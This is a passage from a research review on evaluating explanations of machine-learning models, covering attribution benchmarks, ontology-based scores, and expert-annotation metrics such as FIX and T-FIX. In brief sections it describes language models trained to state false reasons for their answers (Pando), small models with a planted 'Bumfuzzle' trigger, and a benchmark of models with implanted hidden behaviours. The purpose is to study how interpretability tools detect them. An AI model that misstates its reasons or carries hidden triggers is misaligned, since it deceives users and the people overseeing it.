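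However, a method that highlights a known shortcut may also highlight it in models that never learned to use it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs after putting a faint watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. The networks learned the shortcut, as shown by a fall in performance from 0.92 to 0.79 (where 0.5 is chance) on test pictures in which the watermark was equally common in both animals. All five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in these networks, but they also highlighted it in networks trained with the watermark on half the pictures of each animal and in networks trained without it. Whether a picture had the watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the methods highlighted that area, while whether training had made the watermark informative explained at most 3%.

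Some of this highlighting may have been faithful, because a network's output can depend on a watermark that carries no information about the animal. The networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when half the test pictures had one. But the heatmaps could not show which networks had learned the shortcut. Without the control networks, all five methods would have seemed to succeed.

Researchers can train a language model to follow a complete decision rule that they choose. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of a small model, Gemma-2-2B, to answer questions such as whether to buy a car. Each copy followed its own hidden decision tree, which used between one and four of ten listed facts. Some copies also learned to state the true reason for an answer, some learned to state a false reason that cited other facts, and some learned only to answer. A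 stronger language model inferred a rule from ten of a copy's answers, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool. Another model then applied that rule to new cases.

For the copies that gave no reasons, predictions based on the ten answers alone were correct 75.0% of the time. Adding relevance patching, a gradient-based tool, raised this to 79.7%. Accuracy was 74.9% with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into components that people can label, and 73.3% with circuit tracing. When the copies stated their true reasons, accuracy was 81.8%, higher than with any tool. When the stated reasons were false, it fell to 73.1%, below the accuracy from the answers alone.

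Relevance patching helped much more with identifying which facts the rule used than with making predictions. For rules with four facts, the F1 score for naming them rose from 34 to 57, but correct predictions rose only from 57% to 61%, because the exact thresholds were still missing. A correct list of features can therefore do little to help a reader predict the model's output.

### XAI-Units: networks built by hand

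In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) test feature attributions with the equivalent of software unit tests, each of which checks one small piece of a program. For tabular data, they set the weights of small networks directly, so that each network shows one behaviour, and generate matching data. The simplest network returns a weighted sum of ten inputs. In another, switches cancel the effect of numerical inputs, much as a recent dose of a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature less reassuring. In a third, a switch changes an input's weight, as when salary counts for more in the credit score of an older applicant. Other networks compute the logical functions AND and OR.

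The table gives the average squared difference between each method's attribution and the correct one. The scales differ between behaviours, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

| Method | Weighted sum | Cancellation | Interaction | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
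| Input × gradient | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.094 | 3.287 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.355 | 0.352 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.064 | 0.064 |

Every method handles the weighted sum. The first three rely on gradients and fail on cancellation because the cancelled signal has a gradient of zero inside the network, so neither the input nor its switch gets credit. KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling estimate the same SHAP values in different ways, so the large gaps between them presumably come from the estimation rather than from SHAP's definition of a fair share.

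Knowing the whole computation still does not settle what the correct attribution is. Lee and colleagues define it by setting inputs to zero in a fixed order, and the order differs between tests. For an input x and its switch c, the cancellation test removes the switch first:

*φ_c = f(x, c) − f(x, 0) and φ_x = f(x, 0) − f(0, 0)*

The interaction test removes the input first:

*φ_x = f(x, c) − f(0, c) and φ_c = f(0, c) − f(0, 0)*

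Suppose salary has a weight of 1 for young applicants and 3 for old ones, and an old applicant has a salary of 1. The output is 3, and the key credits all of it to salary and none to age. If the key used the order from the cancellation test instead, it would credit 2 to age and 1 to salary, and the methods with perfect scores would have failed. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives 2 to salary and 1 to age, so it gets a less than perfect score under either key even when the software computes it exactly. An applicant might well prefer SHAP's answer because it shows that her age mattered.

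The answer key for another test contradicts the test's purpose. The test covers inputs for which zero is informative, such as a heart rate of 0, and Lee and colleagues want methods to give that zero some credit. But their formula for the key sets the input to zero and records the change in output, so an input that is already zero gets no credit. Five of the six methods in the table match the key and score 0.000.

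The most convincing results do not depend on such choices. In one network, some inputs raise the scores of all classes equally and so cannot affect the predicted probabilities, which means any credit given to them is a mistake. Every method had an error of 0.000 except DeepLIFT, which had an error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to Captum, a popular software library that applied a normalising step in the wrong place, and the error vanished once they corrected it. Anyone using the library's default on a real classifier could have had the same problem without noticing.

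Researchers can also use hand-built networks to check tests of faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues built a network that counts pixels of certain colours, then made a second version that behaves erratically when an image contains an unfamiliar colour, as a trained network might. They ranked attribution methods using a test that restores pixels in order of importance, and compared this ranking with one based on the known correct explanation. The correlation was 0.42 for the original network and 0.02 for the erratic version. This result directly supports the concern that removal tests partly measure how a model responds to unfamiliar inputs.

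### From test models to real ones

Developers usually present an attribution method as suitable for a whole class of models F. Zhang and colleagues write this claim as

*M(method, f) ≥ γ for every model f in F*

where M measures faithfulness and γ is the lowest acceptable score. One model below γ refutes the claim, but one model above it says nothing about the others. A failure on a simple case therefore counts strongly against a method for that kind of behaviour. If a method gives no credit to two inputs that cancel in a small network, a hospital has little reason to trust it with a model in which a drug may mask a fever.

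Such a result applies only to the method as configured. Integrated Gradients failed on the colour-counting network when its baseline was black, but passed when the baseline was the true background, a very dark grey. The result also depends on how the network was built. DeepLIFT's error on cancellation fell from 0.175 to 0.061 when Lee and colleagues trained a network on the same task, perhaps because training spreads the conflict over many neurons.

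Expecting a method's success to carry over to a large trained model requires more assumptions. The large model must show the behaviour that was tested and produce it in a similar way. XAI-Units includes two versions of a small language model that give a fixed response whenever a prompt contains the word "Bumfuzzle". Both do so every time, but the second was trained more aggressively, which ruined its arithmetic. Deleting words one at a time gave the trigger a perfect score of 1.000 in the second version and only 0.078 in the first. *AuditBench* (2026), which covers 56 language models with implanted behaviours, likewise found that success at uncovering them varied greatly with the training technique. The method also needs suitable settings, including a baseline, and a photograph has no true baseline.

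Tests on planted behaviours also assume that these resemble behaviours which arise by themselves. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examines odd responses to realistic prompts. In one case, a model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the parameters "max" and "min" were renamed "a" and "b". Another model then had to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change the behaviour. Three kinds of tool that read a model's internal activity did not improve its predictions, although all three had helped to uncover planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planting leaves conspicuous concepts inside a model that appear nowhere in the prompt, whereas the cause of a natural quirk is already in the prompt and the tools rarely make its connection to the behaviour explicit. The task was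 also different, because the model had to predict the effect of an edit rather than uncover a hidden behaviour, so the origin of the behaviour may not be the only reason the tools did not help. Still, the result is evidence against expecting success on planted behaviours to carry over to natural ones.

None of these benchmarks tests whether a person could understand the explanation. Lee and colleagues leave user studies outside their scope, and an explanation made up of ten correct numbers would get a perfect score on XAI-Units whether or not a doctor could understand it.

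## How can an ontology be used to score an explanation?

Benchmarks with known answers do not account for what readers know. An ontology describes what people know about a domain, such as heart disease, so researchers can compare an explanation with that knowledge without recruiting anyone. The comparison can show whether the explanation uses concepts that experts recognise and how specialised those concepts are. It cannot show whether the explanation is faithful to the model, because the ontology contains nothing about any particular model. Some researchers use scores from this comparison as a proxy for how easily people will understand an explanation, and one group tested that assumption in a user study.

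### What an ontology contains

The core of an ontology is a hierarchy in which each concept is a kind of the one above it. *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI* (Confalonieri and Guizzardi, 2023) gives a small example for heart disease in which typical angina is a kind of chest pain. An ontology can also contain other relations between concepts, and axioms, which are rules about them. An axiom for a university might state that a student can't supervise her own supervisor. Software can use such statements to derive facts that nobody entered, such as that a patient with typical angina has chest pain. It can also make an explanation less technical by replacing "typical angina" with "chest pain".

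The same example lists "asymptomatic" as a kind of chest pain, presumably because a widely used heart dataset has that value in its chest pain type column. People build ontologies for particular purposes, and any score based on an ontology depends on choices like this.

A researcher can score an explanation by comparing its content with an ontology of the subject, such as heart disease. Other ontologies describe evaluation methods and provide a shared vocabulary for how researchers judge explanations. Balbi, Bindt and colleagues present one of these in *A Semantic Framework for Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations in Link Prediction*. It covers explanations of models that guess missing facts in a database, such as which disease a drug might treat. They added concepts for evaluation methods and measures to the existing Explanation Ontology, which describes explanation methods but not their evaluation.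 Researchers can query the extended ontology for measures that suit a given purpose. This makes evaluations easier to find and compare, but it does not score any explanation.

### Scoring the concepts in an explanation

The simplest score is coverage, the share of an explanation's concepts that appear in the ontology. If an explanation of a sepsis alert lists lactate, heart rate and "feature 17", and a medical ontology contains only the first two, coverage is 2/3. Coverage penalises an explanation for including any concept that the ontology's makers left out. For example, an ontology of symptoms might not contain "blood culture ordered", so an explanation would lose points for showing that a model relies on this sign that a doctor suspects infection.

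A stricter score compares the explanation's concepts A with the concepts B in a reference text:

*Jaccard index = (number of concepts in both A and B) / (number of concepts in A or B)*

*Biomedical Hypothesis Explainability with Graph-Based Context Retrieval* (2025) computes this index with terms from UMLS, a large collection of medical vocabularies, and uses a research abstract as the reference. Suppose an explanation names lactate, heart rate and temperature, and the reference names lactate, heart rate, blood pressure and white cell count. They share two of the five distinct concepts, so the index is 0.4. The index doesn't measure what the text claims about the concepts, so "lactate raises the risk" scores the same as "lactate lowers the risk". The paper also reports how many of an explanation's statements lack support from the prediction model, which is closer to a test of faithfulness.

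Generality scores assume that a concept with many others below it in the hierarchy is a general one. A common formula, which follows the work of Seco, counts a concept's descendants:

*IC = 1 − log(descendants + 1) / log(all concepts)*

The more general a concept is, the lower its information content (IC). In an ontology with 100 concepts, if chest pain has 9 descendants, its IC is 1 − log 10 / log 100 = 0.5. A leaf, which has no descendants, has an IC of 1. The top concept has 99 descendants and an IC of 0.

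These values depend on how finely the ontology's makers divided the domain. If they had listed two kinds of chest pain instead of nine, the ontology would have 93 concepts and the IC of chest pain would be 1 − log 3 / log 93, or about 0.76. The concept would look much more specialised, although patients would find it just as familiar. *Exploiting Non-Taxonomic Relations for Measuring Semantic Similarity and Relatedness in WordNet* (2020) describes a different approach, by Sánchez, that uses leaves and the number of concepts above a given one, but it also depends on how far the makers subdivided each concept.

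Information content also provides a measure of how close two concepts are. According to *Semantic Similarity Based on Corpus Statistics and Lexical Taxonomy*, Resnik defined it as the information content of the most specific concept that includes both:

*similarity(a, b) = the highest IC among the concepts that include both a and b*

Cars and bicycles are both vehicles, so their similarity is the information content (IC) of "vehicle". Resnik derived IC from how often concepts occur in text, but the formula also works with descendant counts. In the ontology with 100 concepts, two kinds of chest pain have a similarity of 0.5, whereas typical angina and a postcode might share only the top concept and so have a similarity of 0.

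A researcher can use the similarity between concepts in an ontology's hierarchy to give partial credit when an explanation names typical angina and the experts' list says chest pain. Averaging the similarity over all pairs of concepts in an explanation shows whether they belong together, but they may not need to, because a faithful explanation has to list unrelated things if the model depends on them. Concepts can also be far apart in the hierarchy and still closely related in practice. For example, lactate is a substance and septic shock is a disease, but doctors consider them related. Counting relations other than "is a kind of" reduces this problem if the ontology contains them.

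Checking the direction of an effect requires even more from the ontology. A simple score would be the share of features whose stated effect has the sign experts expect. If an explanation states whether each of five measurements raised or lowered the risk of sepsis, and experts agree with four of the signs, the score is 0.8. Automating this requires an ontology that records which things raise or lower which others, and Confalonieri and Guizzardi know of only a few attempts to define causality within an ontology. Some features also have no single expected sign. Fever and an abnormally low temperature can both indicate sepsis, so a rule that a higher temperature means a higher risk would mark some sensible explanations as wrong.

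All these scores relate an explanation to human knowledge of the domain, and researchers can report them separately from faithfulness. *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2024), which extracts ontologies from a model, treats fit with human knowledge separately from fidelity. It measures fidelity by how much the model's classifications change when they have to go through the extracted ontology.

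### Trepan Reloaded

Trepan, an algorithm from the 1990s, explains a neural network by growing a decision tree that imitates it. It runs the network on real and artificial examples, then repeatedly chooses the question that best separates the network's answers. The usual measure of separation is information gain:

*gain = H(S) − Σ (|Sⱼ| / |S|) · H(Sⱼ)*

S is the set of examples that reach a given point in the tree, and the Sⱼ are the groups the question divides them into. H is entropy, which is 0 when the network gives every example in a group the same answer.

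Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, changed this rule to favour general concepts, which they expected people to find easier. Their version, Trepan Reloaded, reduces the gain of specialised features:

*adjusted gain = (1 − IC) · gain*

Suppose that splitting on marital status has a gain of 0.30 and splitting on gender has a gain of 0.20. If the two features have ICs of 0.73 and 0.50, their adjusted gains are 0.08 and 0.10. The tree will therefore split on gender, although marital status separates the network's predictions better.

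The formula with descendants would give every leaf an IC of 1 and an adjusted gain of zero. Trepan Reloaded avoids this by also counting an empty concept, which logicians place below all the others. In a small example with 13 concepts, "loan applicant" has only the empty concept below it and gets an IC of 1 − log 2 / log 13 = 0.73, so it keeps 27% of its gain. A feature missing from the ontology keeps none of its gain, so the tree can never use it.

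This changed the trees noticeably. In a small tree for loan applications, Trepan Reloaded split on gender first because the ontology ranks gender as more general than being married or self-employed. Education and credit history could not appear because the ontology had no concepts for them. Confalonieri and colleagues suggest that extracted trees could help detect bias, and mention gender as an example. Auditors should be wary of using these trees for this. The ontology led the method to favor gender, so gender's position in the tree is weak evidence that the network relies on it. The tree would also omit credit history even if the network relied heavily on it.

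Fidelity here means the percentage of test cases on which the tree and the network give the same answer. Using the ontology lowered fidelity only slightly, from 89.25% to 88.17% for a network that predicts heart disease and from 92.75% to 92.64% for one that predicts loan decisions. Accuracy against the true outcomes fell more, from 86.02% to 82.80% for heart disease and from 82.43% to 80.87% for loans. Trees with different splits can evidently match the same network's answers almost equally often, so fidelity in this sense does not show which tree reflects how the network reaches its answers.

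For the user study, Confalonieri and colleagues recruited 63 students, friends and acquaintances. The participants were well educated (28 had a doctorate), and 47 were already somewhat familiar with decision trees. Thirty-four worked with loan trees and 29 with heart disease trees. Each group saw trees of three sizes, with up to 10, 20 or 30 internal nodes, and two versions of each size, one from Trepan and one from Trepan Reloaded. Nobody knew which version was built with the ontology.

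The participants watched a short video about decision trees and then did four tasks. In the classification task, they applied a tree to a person described in a table. In the inspection task, they judged whether a statement about the tree was true, such as that education can affect the decision for a woman. In the comparison task, they rated which of two trees was easier to understand. In the last task, which Confalonieri and colleagues call empowerment, they had to find something a rejected applicant could do to change the tree's decision.

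| Task | Correct, Trepan | Correct, Trepan Reloaded | Mean time, Trepan | Mean time, Trepan Reloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 87% | 94% | 43 s | 24 s |
| Inspection | 78% | 90% | 28 s | 21 s |
| Empowerment | 49% | 67% | 117 s | 58 s |

Participants were also more confident with the ontology's trees and rated them as easier to understand. In the comparison task they preferred these trees overall, most clearly among the small and medium ones. The trees were slightly simpler in structure, but the advantage in classification and inspection remained after adjusting for this. In the empowerment task, accuracy improved significantly only for the loan trees.

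The improvement is large, and it is direct evidence that people were better at reading the trees that used general concepts. It does not show that they understood the network better, because the tree determined the right answer to every question. For example, on the inspection question about education, a reader whose loan tree omitted education would be right to answer that it has no effect, even if the network gave it great weight. Similarly, the network might again reject a rejected applicant who followed the tree's advice. A stronger test would have had participants predict what the network would do.

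The study also does not show how much of the improvement came from generality, because using the ontology both favoured general concepts and excluded features it did not contain. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the whole procedure than for the formula. Varying the IC of the features while keeping the same list of permitted features would have tested the score more directly. The comparison also used just six pairs of trees and two ontologies that Confalonieri and colleagues built themselves, each with fewer than 30 named concepts.

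*TREPAN Reloaded* (Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues, 2020), the conference version of the work, defends the loss of fidelity by arguing that anyone who insisted on 100% fidelity would have to keep the network and do without a readable explanation. This is a fair defence of using a surrogate tree, but a less convincing reason to choose this simpler tree over the standard one, because its reader cannot tell which reasons for the network's output the ontology has removed.

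*Combining Machine Learning and Ontology* (2024), a systematic review, found only two studies that used ontologies to explain models, Trepan Reloaded and Doctor XAI. Doctor XAI explains a prediction about a patient by inventing similar patients and fitting a decision tree to the model's outputs for them. It uses an ontology of diseases to choose which diagnoses to hide together. Confalonieri and colleagues report that this can raise fidelity, but the developers did not test whether people understood the explanations better.

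*Concept Tree* (Renard, Woloszko and colleagues, 2019) used a simpler kind of expert knowledge, a standard grouping of 134 economic indicators into eight categories, such as housing and the labour market. Each question in its surrogate tree could use indicators from only one category. With questions that combined three indicators, fidelity was 76%, compared with 72% for Trepan, and with five it was 73%, compared with 71%. Both differences are within the variation between test runs. With one indicator per question, fidelity was 65%, compared with 74% for Trepan. This is puzzling because a single indicator always belongs to a single category, so the rule should not have restricted anything. Chance or a detail of the software may explain the gap. Economic experts judged how readable the trees were, and there was no user study.

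### Matching features inside protein models

The explanations discussed so far use input features that already have names, such as gender or lactate. Researchers who study the internal components of a biological model first have to find out what those components represent, often by comparing them with a database of expert annotations.

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) studied ESM-2, a model that learns to predict missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, from the rest of the chain. They trained sparse autoencoders on the smallest version of the model, turning the 320 neurons in each of its six layers into 10,240 features. They compared each feature with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts mark the binding sites, structural motifs and other regions of known proteins. Swiss-Prot serves as the reference here, as an ontology would, although it is not strictly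 an ontology.

A match means that an internal feature is active where Swiss-Prot marks the concept. Precision is the share of active positions that have the annotation, recall is the share of annotated places that the feature finds, and the score combines them:

*F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)*

Simon and Zou count precision by amino acid and recall by region. For example, one internal feature responds to just two positions in the tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision is perfect, but its recall counted by amino acid is only 0.011, for an F1 of about 0.02. Counted by region, its recall is 1.0, and so is its F1, because it finds two positions in every such region in the test data. Counting recall by region is a sensible correction, but it means that a feature can score perfectly whether it detects two amino acids or the whole region.

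Simon and Zou counted a match when F1 exceeded 0.5 in each of two separate sets of 25,000 proteins. At most 2,548 internal features in a layer matched a concept, compared with at most 46 neurons. Much of that difference arises because there were many more internal features than neurons; the matches made up 25% of the internal features and 14% of the neurons. The difference in range is more impressive, since the internal features matched up to 143 different concepts and the neurons matched only 15.

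As a control, Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and trained new autoencoders on the shuffled model. None of the new features matched a biological concept in Swiss-Prot, but hundreds responded to particular types of amino acid. The original features' matches with binding sites and motifs therefore depend on what the model learned. A feature that detects a single amino acid, such as glycine, is much less informative, because a model with shuffled weights still preserves information about which amino acid it received.

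A match still shows only where an internal feature is active, and the model might not use that feature. To test whether features affect predictions, Simon and Zou artificially increased some of them and watched the output. Three of these features normally respond to glycine in stretches where it occurs at every third position. Increasing them at one glycine raised the predicted probability of another glycine three positions later. Three others had some of the highest F1 scores for glycine in general, up to 0.995, but increasing them changed the prediction only at the position where Simon and Zou intervened. A high score therefore does not mean that a feature influences the model's predictions widely. The experiment covered only a handful of features and a very simple pattern, so it provides little evidence about the thousands of other matches.

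Some matches between features and ontology terms are less direct. *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (Schuster, 2024) used the Gene Ontology, a hierarchy of terms for what genes do, to label internal features of models of single cells. For each feature, the software compares the cells in which the feature is most active with cells in which it is inactive. It identifies genes whose predicted activity differs between the two groups, then looks for Gene Ontology terms that are unusually common among those genes. The groups may differ in many ways, so the terms may describe the type of cell more than the feature. For some features, Schuster instead compared the same cells before and after increasing the feature. For a feature linked to the development of red blood cells, this comparison produced terms for gas transport and the balance of ions. The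 exact terms varied with the type of cell, but their functions overlapped strongly.

Match counts also depend on the model being explained. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (Parsan, Yang and Yang, 2025) compared ESM-2 models with 8 million and 3 billion parameters on 476 Swiss-Prot concepts. The small model matched 72 concepts with one type of autoencoder and 95 with another, while the large model matched 233 with either. The gain was especially large for protein domains, which are long regions with a distinct structure or function. The large model matched about 76% of them, and the small model 20% to 28%. For short motifs, even the large model matched at most 16%.

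The count is probably higher for the large model because that model represents more biology. This doesn't mean its explanations are more faithful, since an equally good autoencoder will find fewer concepts in a model that has learned fewer. The count also depends on the method. In the same small model, InterPLM matched up to 143 of the 433 concepts on its list, or a third, compared with 15% and 20% for Parsan and colleagues. Because the lists and the training differ, results can be safely compared only within one study.

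Gaps in the annotations lower the scores of correct explanations. One internal feature in InterPLM responds to a motif called the Nudix box. It was also active in a protein for which Swiss-Prot lists no such motif. The score counted this as an error, but another database, InterPro, confirmed that the motif was there. Enough gaps can stop a correct explanation from counting as a match. Suppose a feature finds 100 real examples of a motif and nothing else. If Swiss-Prot marks 40 of them, precision is 0.4, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.57, which counts as a match. If it marks only 30, F1 falls to 0.46, which is too low to count. This penalty is larger for models that are better at finding sites experts have missed.

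A feature cannot match a concept that is missing from the database. Swiss-Prot concepts label less than 20% of InterPLM's internal features, and the rest may be meaningless or may represent biology that nobody has annotated. Adams and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, found features of protein models that helped with predictions but had no known function, and suggest that these may reflect unknown mechanisms. Simon and Zou had a language model describe 1,200 of InterPLM's features and then use the descriptions to predict how strongly each feature would respond to new proteins. The predictions had a median correlation of 0.72 with the real responses. How well a description predicted these responses was barely correlated (0.11) with how well the feature matched Swiss-Prot.

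## How are experts' criteria and annotations turned into scores?

An ontology is of little use for scoring heatmaps, which contain no named concepts, or paragraphs, whose claims cannot be fully checked against a list of concepts. For these explanations, researchers ask people to mark what matters in particular examples or to write down in advance what a good explanation should mention. A program then computes how closely an explanation matches those annotations or criteria.

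### Regions and words that people marked

For images, the simplest comparison is the pointing game, which *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced. Its score is the share of heatmaps whose highest point lies on the object that people marked.

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) applied this test to 520 findings that radiologists had outlined on chest X-rays. The highest point of the heatmap from Grad-CAM, a popular method, fell inside the outline for 57.5% of the findings with one network and 38.1% with another. When radiologists marked the most representative point of each finding, their point fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

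Large targets are easier to hit. In one set of X-rays, the first network's heatmaps hit an enlarged heart 96% of the time, and in another they hit thickening of the membrane around the lungs 5% of the time. A heatmap that always peaked near the middle of the chest would presumably also score well on enlarged hearts. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) likewise found the widest gap between Grad-CAM and people for small findings with complex shapes.

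A stricter test measures the overlap between the heatmap and the outline with the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union. Because a heatmap has no edge, researchers must first set a cut-off for how bright a pixel must be to count. For each disease, *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) uses the cut-off that gives the greatest average overlap with radiologists' outlines on a validation set.

For text, *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) gathers seven datasets in which people marked the words or sentences that support an answer. A passage highlighted by an explanation counts as a match if its overlap with a passage marked by a person exceeds 0.5. Overlap is the number of words in both passages divided by the number in either. If a person marks six words and the explanation highlights five, four of them the same, the overlap is 4/7, or 0.57, so the passages match.

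Annotators do not all mark the same words. For yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, individual annotators' markings had an average F1 of only 0.62 against the majority's. Annotators may also stop once they have marked enough to justify the answer, so an explanation can lose points for highlighting good evidence that they left unmarked. For some datasets, DeYoung and colleagues therefore had annotators mark all the evidence in at least part of the test data.

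DeYoung and colleagues use agreement with these markings to measure plausibility, and test faithfulness separately with comprehensiveness and sufficiency. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) makes the same distinction for images. It pairs the pointing game with a test that alters the image, which can reveal a classifier that works well but relies on something people would not expect.

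### FIX: groups of features

A single pixel means nothing to a surgeon, who thinks in terms of organs. Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024), in *The FIX Benchmark*, therefore test whether a method can divide an input into groups that experts would recognise. A feature group is a subset of the input's features, such as the pixels that make up the gallbladder. Where experts have marked their own groups, the score of a proposed group g is its overlap with whichever expert group e fits it best:

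*overlap(g) = the maximum over all e of (features in both g and e) / (features in g or e)*

Each feature then gets the average overlap of the proposed groups that contain it, or 0 if no group does. The FIXScore is the average of these values over all features in the input.

Suppose an image has ten pixels and one expert group, {1, 2, 3, 4}. A method proposes two groups, {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and {5, 6}. The first shares four of five pixels with the expert group, so its overlap is 0.8. The second shares none, so its overlap is 0. Pixels 1 to 4 get 0.8 each. Pixel 5 is in both proposed groups, so it gets the average of their overlaps, 0.4. The other five pixels get 0. The total is 3.6, which is divided by the ten pixels to give a FIXScore of 0.36.

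A method that proposed exactly the expert group would score only 0.4, because the six pixels outside it would still get 0. Jin and colleagues prove that the experts' own groups score a perfect 1, but the proof requires those groups to cover the whole input. When they don't, a method can raise its score by also proposing a group that includes pixels the experts left out. Proposing the whole image as one group scores 0.4, but proposing it alongside the expert group scores 0.52.

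Only two of the six datasets use this overlap formula. In one, surgeons marked the liver, the gallbladder and the area between them that must be clear before a surgeon cuts. The other consists of chest X-rays. Jin and colleagues could not find any that came with both diagnoses and outlined anatomy, so they used a pretrained model, rather than experts, to outline the 14 structures.

The other four datasets use a formula instead of annotations. In maps of matter in the universe, a group scores well if it consists almost entirely of voids (sparse regions) or of clusters (dense ones). In recordings of an astronomical object's brightness, a group scores well if the readings at one wavelength lie close to a straight line without long gaps. For politeness, the formula measures how similar a group of words is to a category, such as apologies, from a published word list. For emotion, it uses a psychological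 model that arranges feelings in a circle by how pleasant and intense they are.

The table gives the average scores for a single group containing the whole input, for random groups, and for the best of the other methods.

| Dataset | Whole input | Random groups | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder surgery | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Maps of matter | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
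| Astronomical objects | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Politeness | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Emotion | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that existing methods agree poorly with expert knowledge. The scores separate better methods from worse ones for astronomical objects and chest X-rays, but on the maps of matter, random groups score about as well as anything else. On the surgery images, treating the whole picture as a single feature scores higher than every real method, although a surgeon would learn nothing from such a feature. Its score is the share of the picture that the largest marked region occupies.

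As printed, the emotion formula would give any group of one word the maximum score of 0.76, even if the word is "the". The formula multiplies a group's average distance from the circle by the average distance between its words, and the score is highest when the product is zero. A word is at distance zero from itself, so the product for one word is always zero. The published average for single words is 0.12, so the software presumably computes something else.

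A FIXScore also depends only on the groups and the input. Several of the methods tested, such as cutting an image into a grid or joining neighbouring pixels of similar colour, do not use the model being explained. The formula does not account for which region matters for a diagnosis, so a neatly outlined left lung gets full credit even when the disease is in the right one. FIX therefore tests whether experts would recognise the parts from which someone could build an explanation. Because no users take part, it is functionally grounded in Doshi-Velez and Kim's classification, although Jin and colleagues present it as a step towards application-grounded evaluation.

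### T-FIX: written explanations

Language models explain their answers in sentences, which have no ready-made groups to compare. In *T-FIX*, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025) adapted the approach to such text. They measure expert agreement, which they call expert alignment.

Instead of marked examples, T-FIX uses a list of criteria for each task, each based on one piece of knowledge that experts use. The sepsis list has nine criteria, including an age of 65 or more, a lactate level of at least 2 mmol/L in the first two hours, and at least two signs of inflammation from a standard set. Because the criteria are specific to the task rather than to particular patients, T-FIX can use the same list to score explanations for patients whom no expert has reviewed.

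A language model (GPT-5-mini in the main experiments) scores each explanation. It first splits the explanation into separate claims and merges any that repeat each other, so that repeating a point does not raise the score. It then drops claims that the input does not support or that do not help explain the prediction. About 77% of claims pass this step, and the rest score 0.

The evaluator then goes through the criteria one at a time and collects the remaining claims that relate to each. It labels each group of claims as a complete match with the criterion (1), a partial match (0.5) or no match (0). Finally, each claim gets the highest score of any group it belongs to, and the explanation's score is the average over all n claims, including the dropped ones:

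*T-FIXScore = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n*

Suppose a model predicts sepsis and gives five reasons:

| Claim | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The temperature is 39.2°C | With the heart rate, a complete match for "at least two signs of inflammation" | 1 |
| The heart rate is 118 | With the temperature, a complete match for the same criterion | 1 |
| The patient's advanced age is a risk factor | A partial match for "aged 65 or more", since the claim gives no age | 0.5 |
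| The patient looks distressed | Nothing in the record supports this | 0 |
| The platelet count is high | The criterion concerns low counts | 0 |

The total is 2.5, and dividing by 5 gives a score of 0.5.

The idea of grouping claims came from the experts, who objected to an earlier version that scored each claim separately. For example, neither a fever nor a fast pulse meets the inflammation criterion alone, but together they do. Taking the highest score across criteria avoids marking a claim down for its weaker links, as an average would. A fast pulse, for instance, is strong evidence of inflammation but only loosely related to some other criteria.

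Because a T-FIXScore averages over claims, it rises when an explanation leaves out a reason that experts would reject. If the model had given only the first two reasons, its explanation would have scored 1. A T-FIXScore also does not fall when an explanation leaves out relevant evidence, whereas a FIXScore falls when groups leave part of the input uncovered. Havaldar and colleagues limit these problems by asking every model for three to five sentences. They also measure how many different criteria the explanations use across a whole dataset, but do not include that number in the score.

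### What the scores showed

Havaldar and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in January 2026. Newer models have since superseded all six. Five of the seven tasks come from FIX or are close variants of FIX tasks, and the other two cover cardiac arrest and sepsis. The chest X-ray task is not included. Each task has 100 examples. The table shows the range across the six models when the prompt asked only for an answer and an explanation.

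| Task | T-FIXScore | Performance on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Maps of matter | 0.74–0.90 | Squared error 0.04–0.10 |
| Astronomical objects | 0.63–0.89 | 4–24% correct |
| Politeness, rated 1 to 5 | 0.83–0.89 | Squared error 0.68–1.05 |
| Emotion | 0.87–0.92 | 27–41% correct |
| Gallbladder surgery | 0.54–0.76 | Overlap with surgeons' regions 0.01–0.29 |
| Cardiac arrest | 0.32–0.68 | 39–68% correct |
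| Sepsis | 0.36–0.56 | 59–65% correct |

Scores were clearly lower in medicine than in cosmology and psychology. Havaldar and colleagues attribute the gap to the need to combine several findings in medical reasoning and the danger of mistakes. Telling the models to reason step by step, question themselves or divide the problem into smaller questions did not consistently help.

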